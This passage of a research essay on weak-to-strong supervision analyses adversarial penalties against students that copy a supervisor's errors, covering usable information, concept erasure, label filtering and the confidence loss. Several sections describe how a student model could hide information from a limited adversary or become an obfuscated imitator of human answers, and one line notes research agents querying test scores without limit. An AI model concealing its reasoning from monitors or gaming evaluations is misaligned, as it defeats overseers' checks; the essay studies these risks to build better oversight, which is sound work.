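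Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the human predictions but more accurate against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions did worse on the results, so choosing a method by its fit to the weak labels would have favoured the wrong ones. However, the data set is small, and Defrance and colleagues note that such data sets are rare.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained models to mark regions of an image, such as a face, and deliberately shrank the marked regions for some of the women in the training data. With half of the women's labels altered, ordinary training scored 93.1% for overlap with the correct regions, with a gap of 5.5 points between men and women. Adding an adversary trained to recognise the group from the model's features lowered the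 score to 92.4% and widened the gap to 6.7 points. On images of cells with two styles of annotation, the adversary helped slightly, raising the score from 91.2% to 91.8% and narrowing the gap from 4.4 to 3.7 points.

The biased labels also hid the damage. When Parikh and colleagues increased the share of altered labels from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on those labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. They warn that an intervention designed to close the measured gap could increase the bias.

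The truth-informed adversary has the same problem if the people who supply its true answers make mistakes. Suppose that in Example 1 these checkers miss half of the supervisor's 200 errors, evenly split between "yes" and "no", and accept those labels as correct. A heavy enough penalty then makes the student give the checkers' answers. The student corrects the 100 errors they noticed and repeats the 100 they missed, so its true accuracy is 90%, although it would score 100% on the checkers' test questions.

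## Adversaries of limited power and students that hide information

The bounds on leakage cover all the information an ideal adversary could extract. A real adversary is a model of limited size, trained for a limited time on questions with verified answers. The penalty covers only what this adversary extracts, so a student might lower its penalty while still fitting the supervisor's errors, by making the information harder to read. Training can produce this result without any intention on the student's part, because it moves the weights toward whatever lowers the total loss.

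### An exclusive-or defeats a linear adversary

Suppose a student's activations hold the truth Y and the weak label W as two separate numbers, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The error indicator E is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activations therefore determine E.

A linear adversary multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability with a logistic function. In Example 1, the error rate is 20% whether Y is 1 or 0, and 20% whether W is 1 or 0. If the adversary predicts 20% for every question, a small change to either weight helps on the wrong labels exactly as much as it hurts on the right ones. Log loss is convex in the weights, so larger changes don't help either. The best linear adversary therefore has a loss of 0.722 bits, the same as predicting 20% every time.

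This result depends on the log loss. A linear rule that only has to flag suspicious labels could flag every question where Y − W is above one half. It would catch the 100 false "no" labels without any false alarms and be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a rule that never flags anything. But the same score ranks the 100 false "yes" labels as the least suspicious, and log loss penalizes that heavily.

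A student can hide less information in Example 2, because 180 of the 200 errors there are false "yes" labels. The best linear adversary extracts about 0.40 of the 0.722 bits.

Giving the adversary the product of the two numbers as a third input is enough to fix it in this case, since E = Y + W − 2YW. Adding a small hidden layer also works. A larger adversary will still fail to detect some kinds of hidden information, and these will be harder to list.

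### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a given reader can compute. Let V be a class of predictors, such as all linear ones. H_V(E | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach on E when it receives Z, and H_V(E) is the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is the difference:

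I_V(Z → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E | Z).

The class V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For the exclusive-or in Example 1, usable information is zero when V is the linear class and 0.722 bits when V also allows the product.

The best adversary in V has loss H_V(E | Z), so training against it adds λ · I_V(Z → E) to the student's loss instead of λ times the full leakage.

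Mutual information and usable information can differ greatly, as encryption shows. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any fact as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from it. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it but low usable information.

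Limiting the adversary's power can make a penalty on activations less strict than one on outputs. The adversary may extract less information from the activations than from the answers, because the student's later layers decode some information that the adversary can't.

### Where a student can hide and where it can't

The training loss is computed from the student's output, so the output has to be readable. This limits what a student can hide from an adversary that has the true labels.

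Suppose the student gives a probability q that the weak label is "yes". An adversary with the true answer can predict an error with probability 1 − q when the truth is "yes" and q when it is "no". Its log loss is then exactly the student's own loss on the weak labels. For any class V that contains this adversary,

loss on weak labels + usable leakage ≥ H(E | Y),

where usable leakage means what S adds, for predictors in V, to what they can already get from Y. The conflict between fit and leakage therefore survives with a very weak adversary. In Example 1, a student with 5% misfit leaks at least 0.436 usable bits to a reader that can only check whether two answers match.

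Careless design can still lose this guarantee. Checking whether two answers match is an exclusive-or, which a linear adversary cannot compute. A single linear adversary that receives the student's answer and the truth as two inputs therefore extracts nothing from the perfect imitator in Example 1. Two linear adversaries, one for questions whose true answer is "yes" and one for those whose true answer is "no", extract the full 0.722 bits, because within each group the student's answer determines E directly.

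The same pair of adversaries works on the student's last layer of activations, since the output is a linear function of that layer. If the adversaries read an earlier layer, the student can decode in the layers after it, and the bound no longer applies to an adversary that can't reproduce what those layers compute. In the extreme case, no adversary in V can extract information about the weak labels' errors from a perfect imitator's activations. The imitator then has no loss on the weak labels and no penalty, so its total is zero at every λ. The truthful student's total in Example 1 is 0.722 bits, which is higher than the imitator's however large λ is.

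An obvious response is to use a larger adversary, which can be built from the same pretrained model as the student. But it also has to learn from the questions with known answers, and there may not be many. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate of usable information can be from its true value. Part of the bound grows with the complexity of V, and part depends only on the number of examples. With 1,000 checked questions, predicted probabilities kept between 5% and 95%, and 90% confidence, the second part alone is 0.67 bits, almost as much as there is to measure. With 100,000 questions it is 0.07 bits. These are worst-case figures, and real estimates can be much closer to the true value, but a powerful adversary with little data may be no more useful than a weak one.

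### Penalising a model for being useful in predicting people

Comparing answers with the truth works only when someone knows the truth. The proposals that the Alignment Research Center reviewed in 2022 were meant for questions whose answers people can't check, so many of them involved examining the model's internals instead.

The Center's contest concerned a "reporter", a model trained to answer questions about what another AI system knows. A good reporter translates that knowledge honestly. A bad one works out what a person would believe and says that. Among the 197 entries were several that tried to detect the bad reporter by its resemblance to a model of people. The Center listed three versions:

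- Train an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations.
- Measure how far one has to alter the reporter before it predicts human behaviour well.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and an accurate predictor of people.

The Center suggested two ways to tell whether a model is predicting people's answers or simply answering well. One is to test its predictions of human answers to questions people are unsure about, since those questions aren't in the training data. The other is to test its predictions of other things, such as how uncertain people say they are.

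Calvin McCarter's entry, which received an honourable mention, used an adversary. McCarter would train a separate simulator to predict how a person would explain an answer. A detector would then learn to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's activations. The reporter would train both to answer questions correctly and to make the detector fail.

The choice of target matters because a reporter that can predict people well can easily output bad predictions when those predictions are the test. McCarter argued that it is harder for the reporter to simulate a person on a real input without leaving a trace in the activations. The detector also doesn't need a list of human errors, unlike an adversary that predicts errors. But an honest reporter and a simulated person respond to many of the same facts, so the detector would have some success against an honest reporter too. McCarter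 had not fully analysed whether the proposal survived the Center's known counterexamples.

### The obfuscated simulator

The Center's counterexample to this family is a bad reporter whose workings are obscured. The Center argues that any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but that nobody can easily adapt to another task. In the extreme case, cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it. The Center thinks that much simpler scrambling would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

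A scrambled imitator would not help an auxiliary model, because unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. The penalty would be low for both the imitator and the honest reporter, so it would not show which of them training had produced.

Training wouldn't necessarily produce the scrambled imitator. To conclude that it would, the Center assumes that imitating people is *much* simpler and faster than honest translation. Imitation plus scrambling is then still simpler and faster than honesty, so a training process that favours simple solutions will produce it. If honesty is only slightly more complicated than imitation, scrambling could add enough complexity that training favours honesty instead.

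For weak labels, the assumption seems doubtful in the case of the language-model students that Burns and colleagues tested. A linear classifier could often recover the true answers from their activations even before fine-tuning, so reporting the truth required little new machinery. The assumption seems more plausible for a future system whose knowledge has no simple counterpart in human concepts, because honest reporting would require a difficult translation, while the system may already have a good model of human opinion.

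The counterexample also doesn't prevent testing the reporter by asking it questions. An obfuscated imitator still gives the supervisor's wrong answers, and anyone with the correct answers can see that they are wrong. So obfuscation defeats the penalties on activations but not the truth-informed penalty on outputs, at least on questions like the checked ones.

### An adversary that learns the facts itself

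In 2021 Paul Christiano considered the related idea of keeping a model from learning much about people, so that honest answers would be easier to learn than imitation. He was sceptical because almost anything people make reveals something about how they think, and the human answers used in training reveal more. He also disliked relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from increasingly sophisticated systems.

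A comment under that post describes the adversarial version and its flaw. An adversary tries to extract the forbidden facts from a model's intermediate states, and the model is trained to make the adversary fail. This measures whether the states contain the facts only if the adversary hasn't already learned them. But facts about people are the same in every training run, so the adversary can learn them and then succeed whatever the model does. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power can prevent this, though the model may then be able to obscure the facts in its states.

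The supervisor's errors on particular questions vary, which makes them a better target than general facts about people. But the problem returns when the errors are systematic. One example is the supervisor that gets all 100 double negatives in Example 1 wrong and makes its other 100 errors at random. An honest student has to notice a double negative to answer correctly, so its activations probably record whether a question contains one. Given the truth, a capable adversary can get 0.269 bits about E from that record alone, exactly as much as it would get from a student that copies the double-negative errors. Because the adversary has learned that the supervisor gets double negatives wrong, the honest student is penalized for noticing them.

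To avoid this, one could penalize the student only for the information its activations add to the question. For an ideal adversary that amount is always zero, as we saw with the input-informed adversary. For a limited adversary it can be positive, because a student that has worked out the supervisor's answer spares the adversary that computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines the quantity needed here, usable *conditional* information, which is what one variable reveals about another to a given class of predictors beyond what a third variable already reveals.

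So a penalty on the student for helping to predict people depends on the adversary's limits. The penalty measures nothing if the adversary is unlimited, but the student can hide information from a limited adversary.

### Information that survives adversarial training

Information can get past an adversary even when it hasn't been deliberately encrypted. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to recover the tweeter's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation, and training made the adversary fail. The data were evenly split, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

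The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker with the adversary's architecture on the network's representations. The table shows the attacker's accuracy.

| Task and hidden attribute | Network trained without an adversary | Network trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
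| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the attacker scored 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. The two had the same architecture, so the adversary's size can't explain the gap. The adversary had to keep adjusting to a representation that changed during training, while the attacker learned from a fixed one.

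The remaining leak is small in bits. An attacker that predicts an evenly split attribute with 56% accuracy has extracted at least 0.010 bits, compared with 0.062 bits at 64.5% accuracy. By that measure, adversarial training removed most of the information the attacker could extract, but the adversary's own score did not show the remaining leak.

Stronger adversaries had mixed results. Using five adversaries at once cut the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also stopped the network from learning sentiment.

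A second version of the experiment is closer to the weak-label case because the hidden attribute helps with the main task. Elazar and Goldberg drew 80% of the tweets with one sentiment from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment from the other group. After adversarial training, the attacker scored 10.6 points above chance, compared with 6.0 points on the balanced data. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties made the leak worse, by up to 9 points, and only the group of five adversaries reduced it, to 8.6 points. A supervisor's errors help with the main task more directly than race did here, because each error determines a label that the student has to fit.

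Xu and colleagues tested a different weakness, dependence on the type of adversary used in training. They trained representations to hide an attribute from one class of neural networks and attacked them with others, on three data sets common in fairness research. The representations mostly hid the attribute from the class used in training and leaked it to the others.

Newer work has narrowed the gap. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attacked representations from fine-tuned language models with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the result of the most successful one. The earlier methods they tested included adversarial training, and the best of them still let attackers predict the hidden attribute 12 to 14 points above chance on three data sets. Their own method, which has no adversary network, minimises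 a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. It brought the attackers close to chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies while trying to preserve the person's profession. When accuracy on gender was down to about 56%, which is roughly chance, a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the better version of the method by Akbari and colleagues. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) is cruder and keeps fewer dimensions of the representation. The attribute became steadily harder to recover as it removed more dimensions, and in some configurations the attackers did little better than chance.

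These results are evidence against the view that information always survives, but they come from tests against particular attackers. Simai and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is gone or "merely harder to recover". Their own guarantee requires perfect independence and perfect reconstruction of the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. They say real training may not achieve either.

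With weak labels, even a perfect eraser could remove the wrong information. Suppose a student's activations hold Y and W in Example 1, and we apply the method of Simai and colleagues to remove E. Keeping only Y meets both conditions of the guarantee, because Y is independent of E, and Y and E together recover W. Keeping only W also meets both conditions. If the student is also training to fit the weak labels, that training favors keeping W, and the eraser then deletes the student's knowledge of the truth. Better erasure would bring real penalties closer to the ideal adversary of the earlier bounds, but it would still be necessary to condition on the truth.

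### Whether hiding costs too much to learn

One reply is that hiding information uses capacity. A student that scrambles its imitation has to encode the supervisor's answer and decode it again before the output, and an honest student could spend that capacity on the task. The Alignment Research Center concedes something similar about a proposal to compress the AI system's state so that it no longer shows what a person would believe. The Center's counterexample is a compressor that itself simulates people, but it is unsure whether anyone could compute this, and it agrees that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

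Suppose a student can hide everything from the adversary, but doing so adds c bits per question to its total loss. Suppose also that training uses log loss with λ above 1, where an ideal truth-informed adversary would make truth optimal. In Example 1, if all errors are predictable, the concealed imitator's total loss is c and the truthful student's is 0.722 bits, so the truthful student does better only if c exceeds 0.722. If the only predictable errors are the 100 double negatives, copying them reduces the loss by just 0.269 bits, so c only has to exceed 0.269. Raising λ further changes neither threshold. In general, concealment has to add more to the loss than copying the predictable errors removes, so it is least attractive when the supervisor makes few systematic mistakes.

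Ordinary training, however, may penalize complexity very little. A large network has spare capacity, and c could be close to zero once training has found a workable encoding. Finding one may not be hard either, because gradient descent can build it up in small steps. Any small change that confuses the current adversary but leaves the student's answers the same lowers the penalty without reducing fit, while a step toward the truth on a wrong label always reduces fit. The adversary then adapts, and the student has to change again. In the tweet experiments, these repeated adjustments were enough to leave a gap between the adversary and a fresh attacker, with no sign of elaborate encoding.

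I would overstate the evidence if I treated those small networks as a model of a capable student with a strong reason to hide information.

The networks were small, and the hidden attributes mattered much less to their main task than a supervisor's errors matter to a student trained on weak labels. Experiments have not yet settled how much a large language model would lose by concealing information under this penalty.

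Elazar and Goldberg recommend not trusting the adversary's score during training, and instead testing the finished model with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. With weak labels, the attackers should come from several model classes and receive the truth, with a separate attacker for each true answer. If one of them beats the adversary, the penalty has left some information in the model. If none does, the student may still be hiding information from all of them, but its answers to checked questions will still show which of the supervisor's errors it repeats.

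## Changing what is fitted instead of adding an adversary

The error-predicting adversary learns from a sample of checked questions, and when a yes-or-no label is known to be wrong, the other answer is right. Anyone who can train the adversary can therefore correct the labels in that sample and fit the student to them, without a second model or alternating updates. The adversary is worth adding only if it has some benefit that corrected labels do not.

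With more than two possible answers, knowing that a weak label is wrong is no longer enough to identify the right answer. But the truth-informed adversary requires the right answer as an input anyway, so the objection still applies to the only version of the penalty that works.

### What a small checked sample can do

Suppose people check 100 of the 1,000 questions in Example 1 and find 20 wrong labels. Correcting them raises the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 82% but leaves 180 errors on the unchecked questions. The best argument for the adversary is that training against it on the checked sample might teach the student to ignore the supervisor's mistakes in general, including those 180.

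Fairness research offers some support. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), an adversary trained on only 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on fairness in most cases. However, a person's gender doesn't reveal their income, so nobody could have used those 500 records to correct the labels instead.

Corrected labels could influence the unchecked questions in the same way as the adversary. The truth-informed penalty acts only on the checked sample, so it can affect other questions only through the student's weights. On the checked questions, corrected labels give the clearer signal because they push every answer toward the truth, whereas the penalty's pushes can cancel out among questions with the same true answer.

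If the supervisor gets all 100 double negatives wrong and 10 of them are in the checked sample, a student that has to treat all double negatives alike is trained on 10 corrected labels and 90 wrong ones. It then fits the labels best by copying the mistake. If each checked question counts more than nine times as much as an unchecked one, the student fits best by answering correctly. This extra weight has the same role as λ in the adversarial method. Both methods fail if the student memorises the checked questions and copies the supervisor everywhere else.

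*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats the choice between weak and high-quality labels as a budgeting problem. It assigns each high-quality label a notional cost of one dollar and, in one comparison, each weak label a cost of ten cents. By that accounting, an adversary that uses checked answers should be compared with a student trained directly on the same answers.

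The checked sample can also show how often the supervisor errs, and the training loss can be adjusted for those errors. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) uses a small trusted set to correct the loss on noisy labels, and its method significantly outperformed earlier ones on image and language tasks. In a simple correction, the student predicts the true label, and the supervisor's error rates convert that into a prediction of the weak label. In Example 1, if the student is certain that the true label is "yes", the converted prediction gives the weak label "yes" a probability of 80%.

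Allowing for the error rate makes the truthful student fit best if the errors are random, but if the errors are systematic enough for a student to predict, it still fits better by copying them. A perfect imitator always gives 80% to the actual weak label, for a loss of 0.322 bits per question. The truthful student gives the weak label only 20% on the 200 questions where that label is wrong, which raises its average loss to 0.722 bits per question.

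### Filtering by trust

The checked questions may be more useful for finding errors on the unchecked ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small network to estimate the chance that the teacher's answer is right from its last-layer activations at the answer's final token. They train this trust function on one labelled dataset and usually apply it to another. They then train the student on the labels with the highest scores. Like the adversary, a trust function predicts errors, but it takes its input from the teacher instead of the student, and it selects training data instead of supplying a penalty.

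The table gives their main results. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Purity is the share of the selected labels that are right.

| Questions | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (multiple choice) | 0.92 | 98% |
| MATH problems | 0.84 | 95% |
| Omni-MATH olympiad problems | 0.83 | 69% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

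Filtering eases the conflict because fitting a label also means giving the correct answer wherever W equals Y. If every selected label is right, E is always 0 and the student cannot leak any information about it. If 98% are right and the errors are evenly split, the loss on weak labels and the leakage must still add up to at least 0.14 bits per question, compared with 0.722 bits in Example 1.

For world knowledge, the trust function learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and then filtered labels for five other benchmarks. The table shows the students' average accuracy in percent. In each row of the table, all the trained students had the same number of examples for each benchmark.

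| Teacher | Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
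| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found no significant difference between filtered and true labels in five of the eight comparisons. Filtered labels were significantly better in one (OLMo2-1B) and true labels in two (OLMo2-13B and Qwen3-4B). These three results are marginal because the test was one-sided, in favour of whichever method had scored higher. A two-sided test would double their p-values of 0.025, 0.026 and 0.032, leaving none of the eight differences significant at the 5% level.

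Some of the filter's success may not carry over to new questions. With both teachers, its AUC was at least 0.996 on the three benchmarks drawn from ARC and OpenBookQA, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two. Trust functions trained on the target benchmarks averaged only 0.82. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the filter's advantage to the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions. Overlap may also contribute, because MMLU is distributed with an auxiliary training set of about that size that includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

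The filter also depends on the format of the task. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of just 0.556 on the multiple-choice questions. The filter therefore needs true labels for questions in the same format as the target, though not for the target itself. On chess, the AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The world-knowledge experiments also used true labels to decide how many labels to keep. They kept as many as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000, and counting those requires the target's true answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer an alternative that uses a calibration sample to find a score above which at most 10% of labels are wrong. On chess, with 3,000 calibration puzzles, this kept 16.1% of the pool, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. But once they allowed for having tried thousands of thresholds,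 no threshold could be guaranteed to meet the 10% limit.

### What a filter leaves out

Filtering raises the share of easy questions in the data. With the smallest Qwen teacher on Omni-MATH, the easiest of five difficulty bands contained 12% of the problems but made up 57% of those selected, while the two hardest bands contained 67% and made up 12%. A student trained this way gets few labels on hard problems, right or wrong, so its answers there depend on what it already knows and how well it generalises.

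Easier questions account for only part of the benefit. On chess, random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set helped the smaller students but not the larger ones. The accuracy of the selected labels doesn't fully explain the benefit either. Replacing the 4.7% of selected moves that were marked wrong in the dataset with the official answers made the 14-billion-parameter student slightly less accurate (43.6% against 44.1%), apparently because some of the "wrong" moves were good alternatives. With an OLMo teacher, the 13-billion-parameter student reached only 41.5% when trained on labels that were 93% right, compared with 54.5% when trained on true labels.

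If the labels are yes-or-no, one could flip the suspicious ones instead of dropping them, which would keep the hard questions. Suppose a filter in Example 1 flags 150 of the 200 wrong labels and 50 of the 800 right ones. Dropping the flagged labels leaves 800, of which 94% are right, while flipping them keeps all 1,000, of which 90% are right. The better choice depends on how much the student needs labels on the flagged questions.

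Simpler filters have done worse. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, trained simple classifiers on the strong model's activations to predict the weak labels, and usually dropped the 10% of examples where the classifier and the weak label disagreed most. This did worse than ordinary training. Such a classifier can learn the systematic errors in the weak labels, and then it agrees with the labels the filter should remove.

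### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' main method leaves the weak labels alone and weakens their pull. Let S now be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and let Ŝ be its current answer, rounded to a plain "yes" or "no". The confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(S, W) + α · CE(S, Ŝ),

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term rewards agreement with the supervisor and the second rewards confidence in the student's own answer. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth or to known errors.

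Training on this loss is equivalent to fitting a mixed label, (1 − α) · W + α · Ŝ, where W is the supervisor's label and Ŝ is the student's own prediction converted to a hard 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor says "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 60%, so W is 0 and Ŝ is 1. If α is 0, the target for "yes" is 0% and training pushes the student toward the supervisor, but if α is 0.75, the target is 75% and training makes the student more confident in its disagreement.

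A perfect imitator still has zero loss, since its own answers are the weak labels. But changing what is fitted affects whether a truthful student stays truthful. In Example 1 with α at 0.75, suppose a student assigns the truth 75% probability on the 200 examples with wrong labels and 100% elsewhere. Each probability equals its target, so training does not change this student, even though its loss is 0.162 bits. A strong enough truth-informed penalty has the opposite problem, because it gives the truthful student the lowest total but training may not keep the student there.

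The effect of the confidence loss therefore depends on what the student has learned by the time α becomes large. If large students tend to learn the task before the supervisor's errors, as the early-stopping results suggest, the loss can preserve the better answers from early in training. But it reinforces the student's wrong answers as strongly as its right ones, so favouring the student where it disagrees with the supervisor helps on balance only if the student is already more accurate than the supervisor.

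The confidence loss raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80% across the language datasets with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It helped little or reduced performance on some datasets, for example where larger models did worse even with true labels.

Burns and colleagues also set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half the answers in each batch became "yes", which was right for their balanced datasets. This usually made little difference but sometimes helped considerably. When the balance is unknown, they suggest estimating it from the supervisor's answers. In Example 2, that estimate would be 66% "yes" when the truth is 50%, so the student would pick up the supervisor's bias toward "yes".

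### Later tests of the confidence loss

EleutherAI tested the method with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about these sizes, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. Two other loss functions gave no more convincing results, and neither did retraining a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers.

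*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports larger effects in both directions. The student was Qwen-14B, and the table gives the share of the gap closed.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
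| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The negative figure means the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Ordinary training on BoolQ had produced a student only one percentage point more accurate than GPT-2, so when the two disagreed, the student was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. That may be why reinforcing its disagreements lowered its accuracy.

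### Using the student's own answers as labels

The selective method in the last column replaces a weak label with the student's own answer when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer. It averages each remaining weak label with the labels of similar questions. To train the classifier, Lang, Huang and Li tested the strong model on ARC, where they had the true answers, and recorded which questions it got right.

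They describe the classifier as generalising across tasks and difficulties, but its performance varied widely. Its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. If the classifier wrongly accepts the student's answers there, the student would be trained on its own mistakes.

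Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a team of Claude agents search for better methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best of four earlier methods that people had tuned closed 23% of the gap. Two of the agents' methods changed the labels or the selection of examples:

- **Label correction** closed 78%. It combines the weak label with the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule, after estimating from the patterns of agreement how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example. Suppose an 80% accurate supervisor says "yes" and the strong model gives "no" 95%. The corrected label is then 83% "no".
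- **Label filtering** closed 75%. It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best match the structure of the strong model's representations, partly by asking whether similar examples have the same label.

Label correction overrides a correct weak label when the strong model is confidently wrong. The filter favours labels that are easy to predict from the strong model's representations, so it could keep labels that are consistently wrong on, say, all long questions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes a more general problem. In its theoretical framework, mixing two biased sources of data generally doesn't lead to the correct function, however much data there is.

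When Wen and colleagues tried label correction on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the model gained half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the way they asked the model for its preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

Another approach keeps the weak supervisor but gives it an easier task. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), the supervisor compares training answers with alternatives written by the model, and the preferred answers form the next training set. This outperformed direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training on comparisons, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time limits. The method is vulnerable to any error that also affects the supervisor's comparisons.

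### What each method needs and misses

| Method | True answers used in training | Errors it misses | If the student is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-informed adversary | A checked sample | Patterns absent from the sample | Penalises only mistakes related to the supervisor's |
| Corrected labels | A checked sample | Patterns absent from the sample | Pushes it toward the truth on checked questions |
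| Trust function | Labelled questions in the same format | Errors that look right in the teacher's activations | Selected right labels push back, but there are few on hard questions |
| Confidence loss | None, apart from the class balance | Errors the student has already learned | Reinforces the mistake |
| Selective method | Labelled questions to test what the student knows | Errors where the student isn't expected to know the answer | May turn the mistake into a training label |
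| Label correction | None | Errors the strong model shares | Can override a right weak label |

The methods that train without true answers still relied on them during development. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the true answers many times while designing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets. Wen and colleagues let their agents query test scores without limit, which they acknowledge effectively made the test set a validation set. EleutherAI concludes that, because tasks vary, developers need a validation set whose answers are more reliable than those ordinary human supervision provides.
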